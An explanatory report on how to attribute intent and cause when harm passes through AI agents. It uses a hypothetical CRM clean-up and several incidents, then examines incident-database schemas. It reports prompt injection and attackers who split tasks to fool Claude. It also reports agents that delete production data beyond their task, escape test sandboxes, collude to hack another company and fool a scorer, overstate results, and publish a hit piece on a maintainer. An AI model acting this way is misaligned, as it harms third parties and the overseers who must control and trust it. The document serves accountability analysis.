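# Attributing Intent and Cause When Harm Passes Through Autonomous AI Agents

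## Who stands behind an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into steps and carries them out, such as searching files, sending messages or changing databases. If one of those steps injures someone, investigators and courts will want to know who did it and whether they meant to. Both questions assume that a person chose the step, but with an AI agent, several people and companies may have shaped the step without any of them choosing it. This is a problem of attribution, which means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a given party, whether or not that party turns out to be liable or to blame.

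There is no agreed definition of "AI agent". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges this and lists features that most agents share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. The ability to act matters most for questions of harm. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes agents from chat assistants by their ability to call other systems and change the data in them, so that a mistake spreads into records and later decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, notes that chatbots often do damage when a human acts on their output, whereas an agent can do it directly. It also warns that verbs such as "choose" and "pursue", when applied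 to software, are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention. These verbs are hard to avoid, and they do no harm as long as readers do not take them as evidence about the software's mind.

### One delegated task

Suppose a small firm services gas boilers and keeps its customer list in online customer relationship management (CRM) software. After ten years the list is full of duplicates. The CRM company charges by the contact, so the owner wants a shorter list. The office manager opens the CRM's built-in AI agent and types, "Clean up our customer records. Merge duplicates and remove inactive contacts." This is an ordinary task for a business agent. Of the 13 business-workflow agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight act through CRM connections and record updates.

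The model receives more than the manager's words. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the system prompt, a standing text that the company offering the agent adds to every session. It also describes scaffolding, the conventional code that joins the system prompt, the user's words and the results of earlier steps into one input, then turns the model's replies into commands for tools.

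Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on tort liability, sets such a session out as a timeline. The user gives an instruction at t0, the agent splits it into subgoals at t1, and from t2 onwards it runs tools, checks the results and sometimes revises the subgoals. At the boiler firm the timeline might go like this:

- t0: The office manager types the instruction.
- t1: The model drafts a plan: find records that share a name, email or address, merge them, find inactive contacts, delete them.
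- t2: It calls the CRM's search function, which returns 312 likely pairs.
- t3: It calls the merge function 312 times.
- t4: Nobody has told it what "inactive" means. It settles on "no call, email or payment for 24 months".
- t5: It calls the delete function on the 1,140 contacts that fit, and reports that the clean-up is complete.

Each tool call is a line of structured text that names a function and the records to apply it to. Whoever wrote the function determines what the call does. For example, merging two records in HubSpot, a widely used CRM, produces one record that keeps most, but not all, of the property values from both, according to HubSpot's *Merge records*. A merge could combine a father and daughter with the same initial and address into one customer.

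The deletions do worse damage. Some customers had paid in advance for a safety inspection every three years, and the firm had no reason to contact them in between. Deleting their records also deletes their inspection reminders. One customer keeps using a boiler that an engineer would have condemned, and falls ill.

### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | At the boiler firm |
|---|---|---|
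| Developer | How the model is trained, and so its habits and refusals | The laboratory whose model reads "inactive" as "24 months without contact" |
| Deployer | System prompt, scaffolding, available tools, default settings | The CRM company |
| User | The task, the access, the approval settings | The owner and the office manager |
| Tool or data provider | What each command does and what data comes back | The maker of an add-on that finds duplicates |
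| Outsider | Text that the agent will read | Anyone who can fill in the firm's enquiry form |

Authors apply these labels differently. Under IMDA's scheme, the boiler firm would itself be the deployer, the manager an end user, and the CRM company a platform or system provider. IMDA adds that one organisation may hold several of these roles at once.

Each party with some control over an agent sees little of what the others are doing. Staufer and colleagues studied Breeze, HubSpot's tool for building agents, which runs on OpenAI's models. They concluded that the finished agent is a joint product of the platform and the business customer, and that neither fully controls or sees the other's part. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Similarly, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers cannot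 fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has built the model into an agent with particular tools and put it to use in a particular setting.

A human could have stopped the run at t5. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion. Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze asks for approval by default, but that automatically started agents can work in the background without it. The boiler firm's safeguard therefore depends on both the CRM company, which lets users switch approval off, and the person at the firm who does so.

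The outsider in the last row needs no access to the firm's systems. Language models take in instructions and data as the same stream of text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, extracted sensitive user information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot by planting instructions in an email. At the boiler firm, a stranger could write in the enquiry form that the assistant should export the full contact list to a certain address before removing anything. The CRM saves the enquiry as a customer note, and the agent reads it at t2. The stranger is still one contributor among several. Ezell and colleagues would count the planted text as a contextual factor and the deployer's failure to filter it as a system factor, both in one chain of causes.

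### Goal, instruction and execution

A delegation chain is the sequence of parties and systems through which a goal becomes instructions and then an act. At the boiler firm, the owner wanted a smaller bill. The office manager gave the instructions, the CRM company added its own through the system prompt, and the software acted on them. None of these people chose to delete prepaid customers. The owner had not thought about deletion at all, and the manager had dead entries in mind. The CRM company wrote its prompt for thousands of firms, and the laboratory had not heard of this one when it trained the model. As Yao describes the general pattern, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how", and the agent may take a harmful path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

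In the version with the planted note, the stranger wants the contact list, while the owner still wants a smaller bill. The software exports the data using the access that the firm gave it for the owner's purpose.

The manager could easily have avoided this by writing a better instruction, but that doesn't work as a general remedy. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that it is impractical to think through every situation in advance and write it into the task. Whoever delegates a task also hands over discretion about how to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 reports of an agent mishandling a delegated task in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In 7.5% of the reports the agent had acted outside the task's scope, and in 4.2% it had taken a consequential step without asking.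 These are shares of complaints from people who chose to post, and when the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the Reddit ranking of failures had almost no correlation with those users' experiences. Agents taking steps the user never chose is therefore a familiar kind of failure, but the Reddit figures can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

Longer chains of delegation make it harder to tell who stands behind an action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If each agent in a chain complies with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, a small misreading at the start reaches the end unchallenged. The logs may also be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that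 hands a task to a second agent, which picks an outside add-on, which calls an online service. The log records the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task.

### Four states of mind

One reply to all this is that the firm chose to delegate and so chose whatever followed. But choosing to run a risk differs from choosing the result, and criminal law has a graded vocabulary for the difference. The mental element of an offence goes by the Latin name mens rea. The best-known American grading is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters were writing mainly for legislatures, which they wanted to drop vague words such as "maliciously" in favour of four defined terms. From most to least culpable, with the office manager as the person on trial and the loss of paying customers'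 records as the result:

- Purposely: causing the result is the person's conscious object. The manager has a grudge against the owner and words the instruction so that paying customers will disappear.
- Knowingly: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. The manager only wants the smaller bill, but has seen the list of 1,140, recognises dozens of prepaid customers on it, and lets the run go ahead.
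- Recklessly: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager remembers that a trial run last month deleted live customers, thinks it could happen again, and switches off the approval step to save time.
- Negligently: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not. It never occurs to the manager that "inactive" might catch prepaid customers, although the inspection calendar hangs above the desk.

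For recklessness, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act, and for negligence, from how a reasonable person would act. Civil courts instead ask whether the defendant used reasonable care.

The tool calls could be identical in all four versions. Nothing in the deletion itself reveals which manager typed the instruction.

The Code requires a state of mind for each material element of an offence (the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result), so one person may have different states of mind for different elements. The manager who forgot the inspection calendar purposely had records deleted, but negligently lost those of paying customers. In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so the manager who recognised the customers' names and carried on did not intentionally destroy their records, though the owner might say otherwise. The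 Code also defines an act as a bodily movement, and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Under those definitions, a prosecutor would have to start from something a human did, such as typing the instruction or switching off the approval step, rather than from the delete command.

### Five questions, and one ambiguous word

People who ask who was responsible for the sick customer may be asking any of five things.

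1. Who did the act? The software issued the delete command, using access that belonged to the firm.
2. Who caused the harm? Probably several parties. Without the owner's wish for a shorter list, the manager's wording, the CRM company's settings or the model's reading of "inactive", the record would still be there.
3. Who had what state of mind? Each person needs a separate answer. The manager may have been negligent while a product manager at the CRM company, who had read complaints about the same fault and shipped the tool anyway, was reckless.
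4. Who is legally liable? That depends on the branch of law. Criminal liability generally needs a wrongful act together with a guilty mind, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains. Under strict product liability a manufacturer can owe damages however careful it was.
5. Who is morally to blame? Perhaps someone whom the law cannot reach, or perhaps no one, a possibility that philosophers discuss under the names "many hands" and "responsibility gap".

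Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The firm might owe the customer compensation even if everyone in it behaved decently, and the product manager might deserve blame without having broken any law.

"AI agent" names a kind of software and implies no legal status, but the word "agent" makes it easy to jump from the first question to the fourth. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a sales representative does when signing a contract for an employer. Software does not have this relationship to the boiler firm just because it is called an agent. Gabison and Xian explain that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which current AI agents cannot do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which favors treating AI agents as actors rather than mere tools, points to another difference. A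 traditional agency relationship has two parties, whereas here the developer is a third and sets the limits of what the software can do. A court might still hold the firm to what the software did, but it would need a reason other than the shared word.

### What a two-box form leaves out

Suppose someone reports the case to an incident database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and the form has boxes for "human or AI?" and "intentional or not?". Choosing "AI" accounts for the delete command but leaves out the manager and the CRM company, while "human" accounts for the instruction even though no human picked those 1,140 records. The second box has a similar problem, because the deletion was intentional but the illness was not. Yao finds the same either/or choice in legal and public debate, where people tend to treat the agent as a tool and blame the user, or treat it as a product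 and blame the company that built it, although tort law has long had ways to divide liability among several parties.

The planted note makes the second box even harder to fill in. The stranger meant to take the contact list, the manager meant to tidy it, and the CRM company meant neither. Whether the clerk ticks "intentional" because of the stranger or "not intentional" because of the manager, someone reading the entry later could not tell whose intent it records.

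## What happened in the main cases?

Unlike the boiler firm, the cases in this section are real, and they differ in what the people involved intended. In one, spies set out to break into other people's computers and used software to do most of the work. In the others, as far as anyone has shown, the people involved wanted something ordinary, such as a repaired test server or a benchmark score, and the software caused harm along the way.

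Most public information about these cases comes from parties with a reputation to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated their own models, and the founder of PocketOS described his own company's outage. Outsiders have checked only some of this information.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. It published its findings on 13 November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic judged, with high confidence, to be backed by the Chinese state had used the tool to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them and stole data.

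The attackers chose the targets and built software around Claude that gave it one task after another. They broke the operation into small technical requests that each looked harmless on its own, and told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, such as to approve moving from surveying a target to breaking in, or to decide which data to take.

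That percentage measures labour and is a poor guide to who was in charge, because people still took the few steps that decided who got hurt. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the attackers acted purposely, but they kept their real goal out of the text that Claude received. An investigator who had only the prompts would see a security firm doing its normal work.

Security researchers outside Anthropic complained that it had published none of the technical traces needed to check its account, and some doubted that so much of the work was automated. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting stolen credentials that turned out not to work. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. If the sceptics are right, humans did more of the work than Anthropic believes, which would make the attackers' responsibility even clearer.

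### A deletion that nobody asked for

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, for a routine task involving its staging environment, a separate version of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

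In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent ran into a mismatched credential that weekend and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. The volume held both the live database and the backups, so a single call lasting nine seconds deleted both.

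On Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from a three-month-old backup, payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and by Monday 27 April it had restored the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

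Everyone agrees that no human asked for the deletion. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes an agent that treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The dispute is about who made that possible. Crane blames Anysphere, whose advertised guardrails did not stop the command, and blames Railway more, for carrying out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation. Critics on social media replied that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane as answering, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

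The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab counters that some were limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Crane's claim is therefore too strong, but Railway's reply doesn't fully answer him. None of the token types Abdelwahab lists limits which operations are allowed, so narrowing the "domains" token might have protected other projects without stopping it from deleting a volume. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay already used on its website to deletions made this way.

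When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and the press reported the reply as a confession. The reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that presupposed a fault. The rule it quoted from its instructions is also narrower than the headlines imply. It forbade destructive *git* commands, which alter a code repository, and the agent stretched it to cover a storage volume. The agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging matters more for state of mind. If such a guess really was at work, the case looks less like deliberate destruction and more like the office manager who forgot the inspection calendar.

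Nine months earlier, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives. Like Crane, Lemkin recovered the data. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, so his agent violated a direct order, whereas Crane's violated general rules.

### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

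Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had compromised some of its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing at the time.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must build a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI wanted to learn the most its models could do, so, according to its later technical report, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products and without those products' standing instructions to stay within bounds. It also let some agents reason for much longer than its customers' agents can. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The internal model did most of the damage.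 Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment with no direct internet connection, though all of them could reach a shared service for installing software packages.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents had found a way to talk by leaving messages in the package service, which nobody had intended for that purpose.

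On 8 July, agents reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customers' accounts on four other services. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own network until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face a day later.

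No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Staff had, however, seen earlier episodes of the same kind:

- In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in this way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
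- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They shut it down and put fixes in place.
- On 7 July the cyber tests started again.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at that point. A prosecutor weighing a charge of recklessness would want to know who did, which the published timeline does not show.

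The agents' goal is also disputed. In July OpenAI reported that they had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, and it maintains that view in its technical report. OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who interpreted the evidence differently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked.

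To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal answers. But on this account, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, and hundreds of them broke into another company's servers to find a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

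METR's version explains why agents that already had the flags kept going, but the investigation behind it had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. In both versions, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither version includes evidence that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Still, the investigators have not settled the motive, so a database entry that gives it as "to steal benchmark answers" would go beyond their findings.

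METR also found that agents took instructions from other agents. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which others split up and passed on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI wrote the original instruction, but some of the orders that led towards Hugging Face came from other agents, and an investigator who looked only for human instructions would miss them.

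### Four tests with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner, the security-testing firm Irregular. Each exercise gave the model a made-up scenario and a target machine, and asked it to break in and retrieve a hidden flag. The prompt told the model that this was a simulation without internet access. That was false. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Nor did the prompts set any limit on where the model could look. What followed depended on the model:

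- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Its written reasoning recognised the company as real but took it to be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered.
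- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had tried to abort its task and could not.

Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for fake ones. By September, after further tests of what the models had believed, it held that the models had slanted the evidence towards the convenient conclusion and acted recklessly. It also regretted having relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic uses "reckless" to mean willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The Model Penal Code also requires awareness of the risk, so Anthropic's finding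 doesn't establish recklessness in law.

There is evidence for both explanations. Irregular's misconfiguration also affected a competitor's models. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models, also told that it had no internet access, attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Two developers' models made nearly the same mistake in the same test environment, which suggests that the environment was a cause. The evidence for the other explanation is that the research model stopped and Opus 4.7 continued, although both had been told the same thing about the internet. That contrast is unreliable, because when Anthropic re-ran the research model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking.

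A prompt stating which systems were in scope might have helped, as Anthropic suggested in July, but a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives some reason to doubt it. The institute's prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, yet the institute still counted 19 events in which models from two labs went beyond the test. However, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they could use it for, and OpenAI reports this as a possible contributing cause.

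METR agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR appears not to have published any findings by early December 2026, so the account above still comes only from Anthropic. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

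### An attack on a volunteer

The last case, which involved no break-in, began in February 2026, when an account named MJ Rathbun offered a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, that would make some of its code run faster. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone set up an agent and leave it to work. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project wanted a human behind every contribution and had set this job aside for newcomers to learn on.

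The agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name. It had researched his record as a programmer, and it accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent later posted an apology. The harm to his reputation is hard to measure because much of it depends on who finds the post in future and whether they believe it.

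At first nobody knew who was running the agent. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could help scientific software. By this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to write a blog, had mostly left it to answer comments by itself, and had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator could not say where some of the lines had come from. There is also no single developer to ask, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

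None of this is easy to verify. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had written the post without being told to, but could not rule out that the operator had prompted it. If the operator asked for the attack, they supplied both the goal and the instruction, and the agent did little more than write the post. If not, the operator supplied a combative character and a place to publish, and the choice of victim came from the agent's run. An anonymous statement can't settle which happened, and the operator, who could, has good reason to prefer the second account.

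### Who supplied what

In the table, "access" means whatever put the act within the agent's reach, whether or not anyone had given permission.

| Case | Goal | Instructions | Access | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The attackers, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state | The attackers, posing as security testers | The attackers' own software, built around Claude Code | Claude for most steps; people at the main decision points |
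| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS, which wanted a routine task done in staging | PocketOS's task and project rules; Anysphere's system prompt | A token that PocketOS created and Railway made valid for deletions | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, which wanted to measure hacking ability; the aim of cheating arose among the agents | OpenAI's test prompts, then messages from other agents | OpenAI's package service, through flaws nobody had known of; credentials that third parties had left exposed | About 700 agents, running two OpenAI models |
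| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July and September 2026 | Anthropic, which wanted to measure hacking ability | Anthropic's prompts, for scenarios that Irregular built | An internet connection left open by mistake in Irregular's test environment | Four Claude models, each instance working alone |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | The operator, who wanted bugs fixed; who wanted the attack is unknown | The operator's brief messages and a personality file that the agent could edit | The operator, who let the agent post in public unsupervised | An OpenClaw agent, running models from several companies |

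## How do incident databases record cause and intent?

Comparing five cases required a table with separate columns for goal, instructions, access and act. Incident databases use an incident schema, a fixed set of fields with a fixed list of permitted values, because nobody could count or compare the entries if every case had its own columns.

Most of the schemas below describe cases in the AI Incident Database, whose editors can add a case without settling anyone's intent. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". For cause, editors apply a but-for test, counting an AI system as "implicated" unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Atherton and McGregor warn that an implicated system need not be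 the sole cause, and that developers, deployers, operators and users may share responsibility.

Editors then name the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. "Deployer" includes anyone who intentionally used the system, even an attacker. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Meta in which the database lists the hackers as deployers alongside the company, whose AI system they exploited. The deployer field shows that both were involved, but not that the hackers wanted the harm and Meta did not. Coders need a field for intent to record that kind of difference.

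### The MIT fields

The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository is perhaps the most prominent scheme for classifying causes, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. It was not designed for incidents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it to sort written descriptions of risk, of which their collection now holds 1,725 from 74 published frameworks. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that uses a language model to apply the same three fields to real events. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, as it stood in 2026, gives results for 988 incidents:

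| Field | What the coder decides | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what the source presents as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal" | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Whether the risk arose before or after deployment, meaning use by end users and not only by developers | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

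Each incident gets one value per field. "Intentional" means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. The page's examples differ on this. Its example of an intentional risk is an AI that people programmed to deceive, so the goal belongs to the programmers. Its example of an unintentional risk is an AI system "inadvertently" developing biases.

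The two main values also group together some of the four states of mind that the Model Penal Code separates. Someone who wants a harm and someone who knows it is practically certain both expect it, so both count as "intentional". Recklessness and negligence presumably both count as "unintentional", so the office manager who switched off the approval step after a bad trial run would get the same label as the one who never thought about prepaid customers.

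Of the 988 incidents, 416 are intentional, but only 289 have "human" or "other" as the main cause, so at least 127 must combine "AI" with "intentional". In these entries, the entity and intent fields may describe different parties. Some might involve software pursuing a harmful goal of its own, but many are more likely to be frauds or disinformation, since 283 of the 988 incidents fall under the MIT category for malicious actors and misuse. In a deepfake scam, for example, "AI" would refer to the software that made the video and "intentional" to the scammer who wanted the money, but the entry would read as though both described the same party.

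The label "other" could cover cases with shared causes. In the version published in *Patterns* in March 2026, Slattery and colleagues use it for unclear cases and for risks that arise from human-AI interaction rather than from either alone. They give 21 percent of their coded risks this label, and acknowledge that the taxonomy simplifies reality. The incident page defines "other" without mentioning interaction, and fewer than 1 percent of its incidents have that label. Real events usually come with more detail than general descriptions of risk, which may partly explain the gap. Still, a reader would see a sign of a shared cause in almost none of these 988 entries.

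### One case, coded twice

The Hugging Face break-in shows what happens when a coder has to choose whose goal to use.

| Field | Starting from the agents' goal | Starting from OpenAI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get through the test by cheating | Measure how well the models can hack |
| Entity | AI: agents left the test environment and broke into another company's servers | Human: OpenAI's staff lowered the safeguards and restarted the tests after earlier warnings |
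| Intent | Intentional: breaking in was an expected step towards the goal | Unintentional: no one has shown that OpenAI expected the break-in |

Both columns fit the definitions. The intent field requires only a goal and an expected outcome, so a coder can fill in the first column without deciding whether software has a mind. For the second, the MIT definition of a human cause includes "improper use of AI systems", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI's technical report supports both columns in one sentence, which describes the models' actions as "unintended" and a by-product of the models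 "attempting to solve" the evaluations.

A coder in a hurry might well pick "AI" and "unintentional", taking the first from the break-in and the second from OpenAI's statement. That is also defensible, but it hides both facts that make the case interesting. The case would not appear under "AI, intentional" for someone looking for harmful goals pursued by software, or under "human, unintentional" for someone looking for human carelessness.

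The choice may also depend on which article the coder reads first, because the entity field records the cause as the source presents it. The AI Incident Database's entry for this case, *Incident 1604*, links to a Guardian article headlined "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals" and to a New York Times article about two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives months earlier that the company was not careful enough about security. The editors list OpenAI as developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, but give no value for intent.

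Even the timing is uncertain. Both models were running in an internal test, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, while OpenAI had not released the other model. A coder could choose "pre-deployment" because of the test, or "other" because the case involves models from both phases.

### A malfunction, or a misuse?

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a separate monitor that uses language models to find and label incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. An event therefore qualifies whether somebody misused the system or the system failed, and no one has to establish intent.

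The monitor's software can describe cause poorly when it explains why an event qualifies. In the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the AI-generated explanation attributes the attack to a "malfunction during testing". "Malfunction" fits the containment, which failed, but it fits the models less well, since OpenAI was testing their ability to hack and they hacked very effectively. The word also doesn't cover the agents' goal or the decision to restart the tests.

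A second entry on the same event, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), calls it a "direct misuse and malfunction of AI". Misuse normally implies that someone misused the system, but the entry names no one. It also dates the hack to 22 July, more than a week after the agents broke in. There may be two entries because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views. Still, anyone counting malfunctions and misuses would get different totals depending on which entry they used.

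### Schemes that specify more

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) included a field called "probable level of intent" in an early scheme for the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv0* page defines an incident as "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved roughly as at least one responsible person or organisation expected, and as an "accident" if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly. Coders labelled 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected.

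This definition specifies whose view matters better than MIT's does. A separate field lists up to three responsible parties, meaning those with operational control over the system or over those who had it. But the intent label does not identify which of them expected the outcome. The record can also omit an outsider. If a stranger plants a note that makes the boiler firm's agent export its contact list, neither the firm nor the CRM company expected the theft, so the coder would label it an accident unless they decided that the stranger had taken operational control.

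CSET's 4 percent and MIT's 42 percent measure different things, because both the definitions and the cases differ. Self-driving cars, recommendation engines and facial recognition were among the most common applications in CSET's batch, while the MIT counts include 193 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

In a later version, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, coders decide whether people intentionally developed or deployed the AI to cause harm and, if so, whether the resulting harm was the one they expected. This separates intended harm from side effects, which MIT's single label cannot do. For the Hugging Face incident, the answer would be no, because OpenAI wanted its models to attack practice targets, not another company. The field does not record the agents' own goal. Another field covers AI systems interacting with one another, with a note that this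 "happens very rarely", though about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident.

CSET's later paper *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* identifies six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents. Its top-level division is again binary, separating intentional from unintentional harm.

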